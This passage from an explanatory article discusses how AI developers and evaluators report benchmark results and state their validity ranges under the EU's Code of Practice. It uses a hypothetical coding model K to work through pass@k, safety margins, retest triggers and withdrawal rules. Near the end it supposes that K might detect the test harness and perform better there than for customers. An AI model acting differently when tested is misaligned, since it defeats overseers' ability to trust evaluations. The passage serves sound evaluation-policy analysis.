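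Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how evaluators elicited and scored the model's performance, and what remains uncertain about how people will use the model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is similar to the withdrawal entry in K's statement.

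The public may see little of this, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies can also comply with the AI Act without following the Code, but the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on such models began on 2 August 2026.

### What companies and evaluators publish

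Published results usually lack even the basic entries. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks to audit public reporting. Its system traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually the model's accuracy on the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500.

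The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, most often the limit on output tokens. Every result from an agent test lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

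Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields they looked for, or 10.7%. This figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because the system takes most of the background information from separate benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with a thorough paper but no card would appear mostly blank.

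The same caution applies to expiry. Nobody had filled in the system's field for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but the field is new and voluntary, and the software doesn't search for the information elsewhere. The audit therefore can't establish that no evaluator publishes a full range. A fuller statement may also exist in a confidential report to the AI Office.

Some evaluators publish large parts of a validity range. METR reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules, and ARC Prize reported results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. NIST has set limits in advance on how to interpret results from its new AITE programme, which tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few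 datasets and tasks.

Companies publish many of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reported pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

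Those details change what a score means. If K's attempts were independent and each had a 55% chance of success, its pass@5 score would be 98% (1 − 0.45⁵). The actual score would be lower, because K would repeatedly fail some of the same issues, but it could still be far above 55%. A card that gives a score without the number of attempts omits part of the range.

Readers also need to know how long testing lasted. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an outside team finds no dangerous ability in that time, that is weaker evidence of safety than the same finding after a month.

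### From a score to a threshold decision

The Code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to apply a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, but requires it to account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after the test, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

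Suppose K's developer uses the coding suite as an early warning of the ability to automate AI research, with a threshold at 70%. K scores 55%. Sampling error could add 6 points, and a tenfold larger budget could add about 10 if the slope stayed the same. Together these would bring the score to about 71%, so the developer can't report with confidence that K is below the threshold.

Adding the two allowances is deliberately cautious, because both are unlikely to reach their limits together. The 10 points are also an extrapolation that only a run with a larger budget could confirm. But the calculation shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. If the developer thinks nobody would use 100 million tokens on a task, it can state and defend that view. It can also apply the safeguards for the higher level without claiming that K has reached it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

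### When a range should expire

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger because it requires no monitoring. Under the Code, companies must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if they are due to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe".

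The exemption for an unchanged model makes sense if the claim covers only the original 400 issues, because K's weights won't change by March and its results on those issues should stay much the same. But the task population consists of recent issues, and by March some of them will involve software libraries that weren't in K's training data. A claim about the best available model goes out of date much faster. If time horizons double every 212 days, as Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 in six months.

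Growth in capability can itself be a reason to retest. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Under its framework of the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to retest at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, but the old rules show that a developer can set numerical thresholds for retesting.

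The Code lists changes that call for an updated report, including further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and new ways of using the model. METR's (2025) outline for company frameworks, which follows the Code, also includes trigger points for both quick and full evaluations. A new harness would end K's range at once, since nobody has tested K in it. A product for people who can't read code would also end it, because the extension to accepted code assumes that a maintainer reviews each patch.

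Saturation affects comparisons between models before it affects K's own result. An evaluator could plan in advance to audit the evaluation once any model passes 80%. OpenAI did not do this for the two SWE-bench evaluations it later withdrew. K's 55% might still be sound at that point, unless the audit found that faulty tests had changed K's score too.

The strongest reason to withdraw a range is a failed prediction. K's range predicts that it will resolve about 55 of every 100 new issues from the same kind of project. The original estimate has a standard error of about 3 points and a new sample of 100 adds about 5, so the difference between them has a standard error of

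√(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 11 points either way, hence the limits of 43 and 67. If the original claim is right, each check has about a 5% chance of leading to a mistaken withdrawal. If K's true success rate on new issues is 40%, a check has about a 75% chance of detecting the problem. If it is 50%, the chance is about 10%, so passing one check is weak evidence that the original figure is exactly right.

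The claim should also be withdrawn if the result is 67 or more. Buyers might welcome a result that high, but a safety official would need to know that the test had understated K's ability.

The Code has a more general rule that a company must update its report if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations", or after a serious incident involving the model. The update must record what changed and why. Evaluators who withdraw a public range should keep the old statement online and add the reason for withdrawing it, because buyers and officials may already have relied on it.

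### Objections to stated ranges

Critics can fairly object that a range looks more precise than the evidence behind it. K's 6-point margin, for example, doesn't account for faulty tests or memorised answers. The developer can meet much of this objection by separating data from judgement and by leaving out a number where the evidence can't support one. The problem returns at a threshold, where someone has to turn the judgements into a yes-or-no answer. The best the developer can do there is to show how the answer depends on each judgement, as in the 71% calculation.

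Developers could also write ranges in their own favor. K's developer might say it would withdraw its claim only if K resolved 30 or fewer of 100 new issues. The statement would still look complete, but if K's true rate were 40%, a check would have about a 3% chance of detecting the problem, compared with 75% under the original rule. A developer can also exclude every language in which the model does badly while advertising it as a general coding tool.

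Setting the claim and the withdrawal rule before anyone sees the results would prevent some of this. Reuel and colleagues include a field for registering them in advance, but nobody had filled it in. Outside evaluators should also choose the new issues and run the checks, because otherwise stated ranges don't meet this objection. Charnock and colleagues point out that such checks require continued access to the same model version, even after the company replaces it.

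The amount of work depends on which entries the evaluator fills in. Most of the conditions in K's statement are already in the logs, so writing them down takes little time. Gathering evidence for extensions takes longer. If each review took 20 minutes, maintainers would need 40 hours to review the 120 patches, and someone would have to find maintainers willing to do it.

Release schedules are a harder constraint. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, far longer than outside teams had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests take up staff time and can interfere with releases. They propose matching evaluators' access to the size of the change, with basic access for a minor update and much deeper access for a step change in capability. They also think common standards would reduce the time companies and evaluators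 spend negotiating terms.

A developer can also publish a narrow range at release and extend it later. K's developer could report the 55% in September and leave the entry on accepted code blank until maintainers had reviewed the patches. This answers the cost objection for ordinary products, but not for dangerous capabilities, where the missing evidence may be the reason to delay the release. The Code allows a company acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days for its full report, but the interim report must already contain the justification for release and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

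Nobody can list every condition that might make a result fail. A stated range partly solves this by treating every condition it doesn't name as untested. K's evaluator didn't have to think of Rust to exclude it, because the claim covers only Python and Java. New kinds of use also start outside the range by default, which helps with Paskov and colleagues' concern that rigid standards would quickly go out of date.

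A claim can still fail inside its stated range because of a condition that evaluators don't know about. K might detect the test harness and perform better there than it does for customers, or its developer might change how it serves the model without announcing it. The quarterly checks would probably catch a large drop in performance if evaluators ran some of them through the ordinary product. They would be of little use for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, or for a catastrophe too harmful to wait for. Evaluators can't rely on failed predictions to show when to withdraw a range for those risks, so the range needs an earlier expiry date and new tests whenever the model, its tools or its users change.
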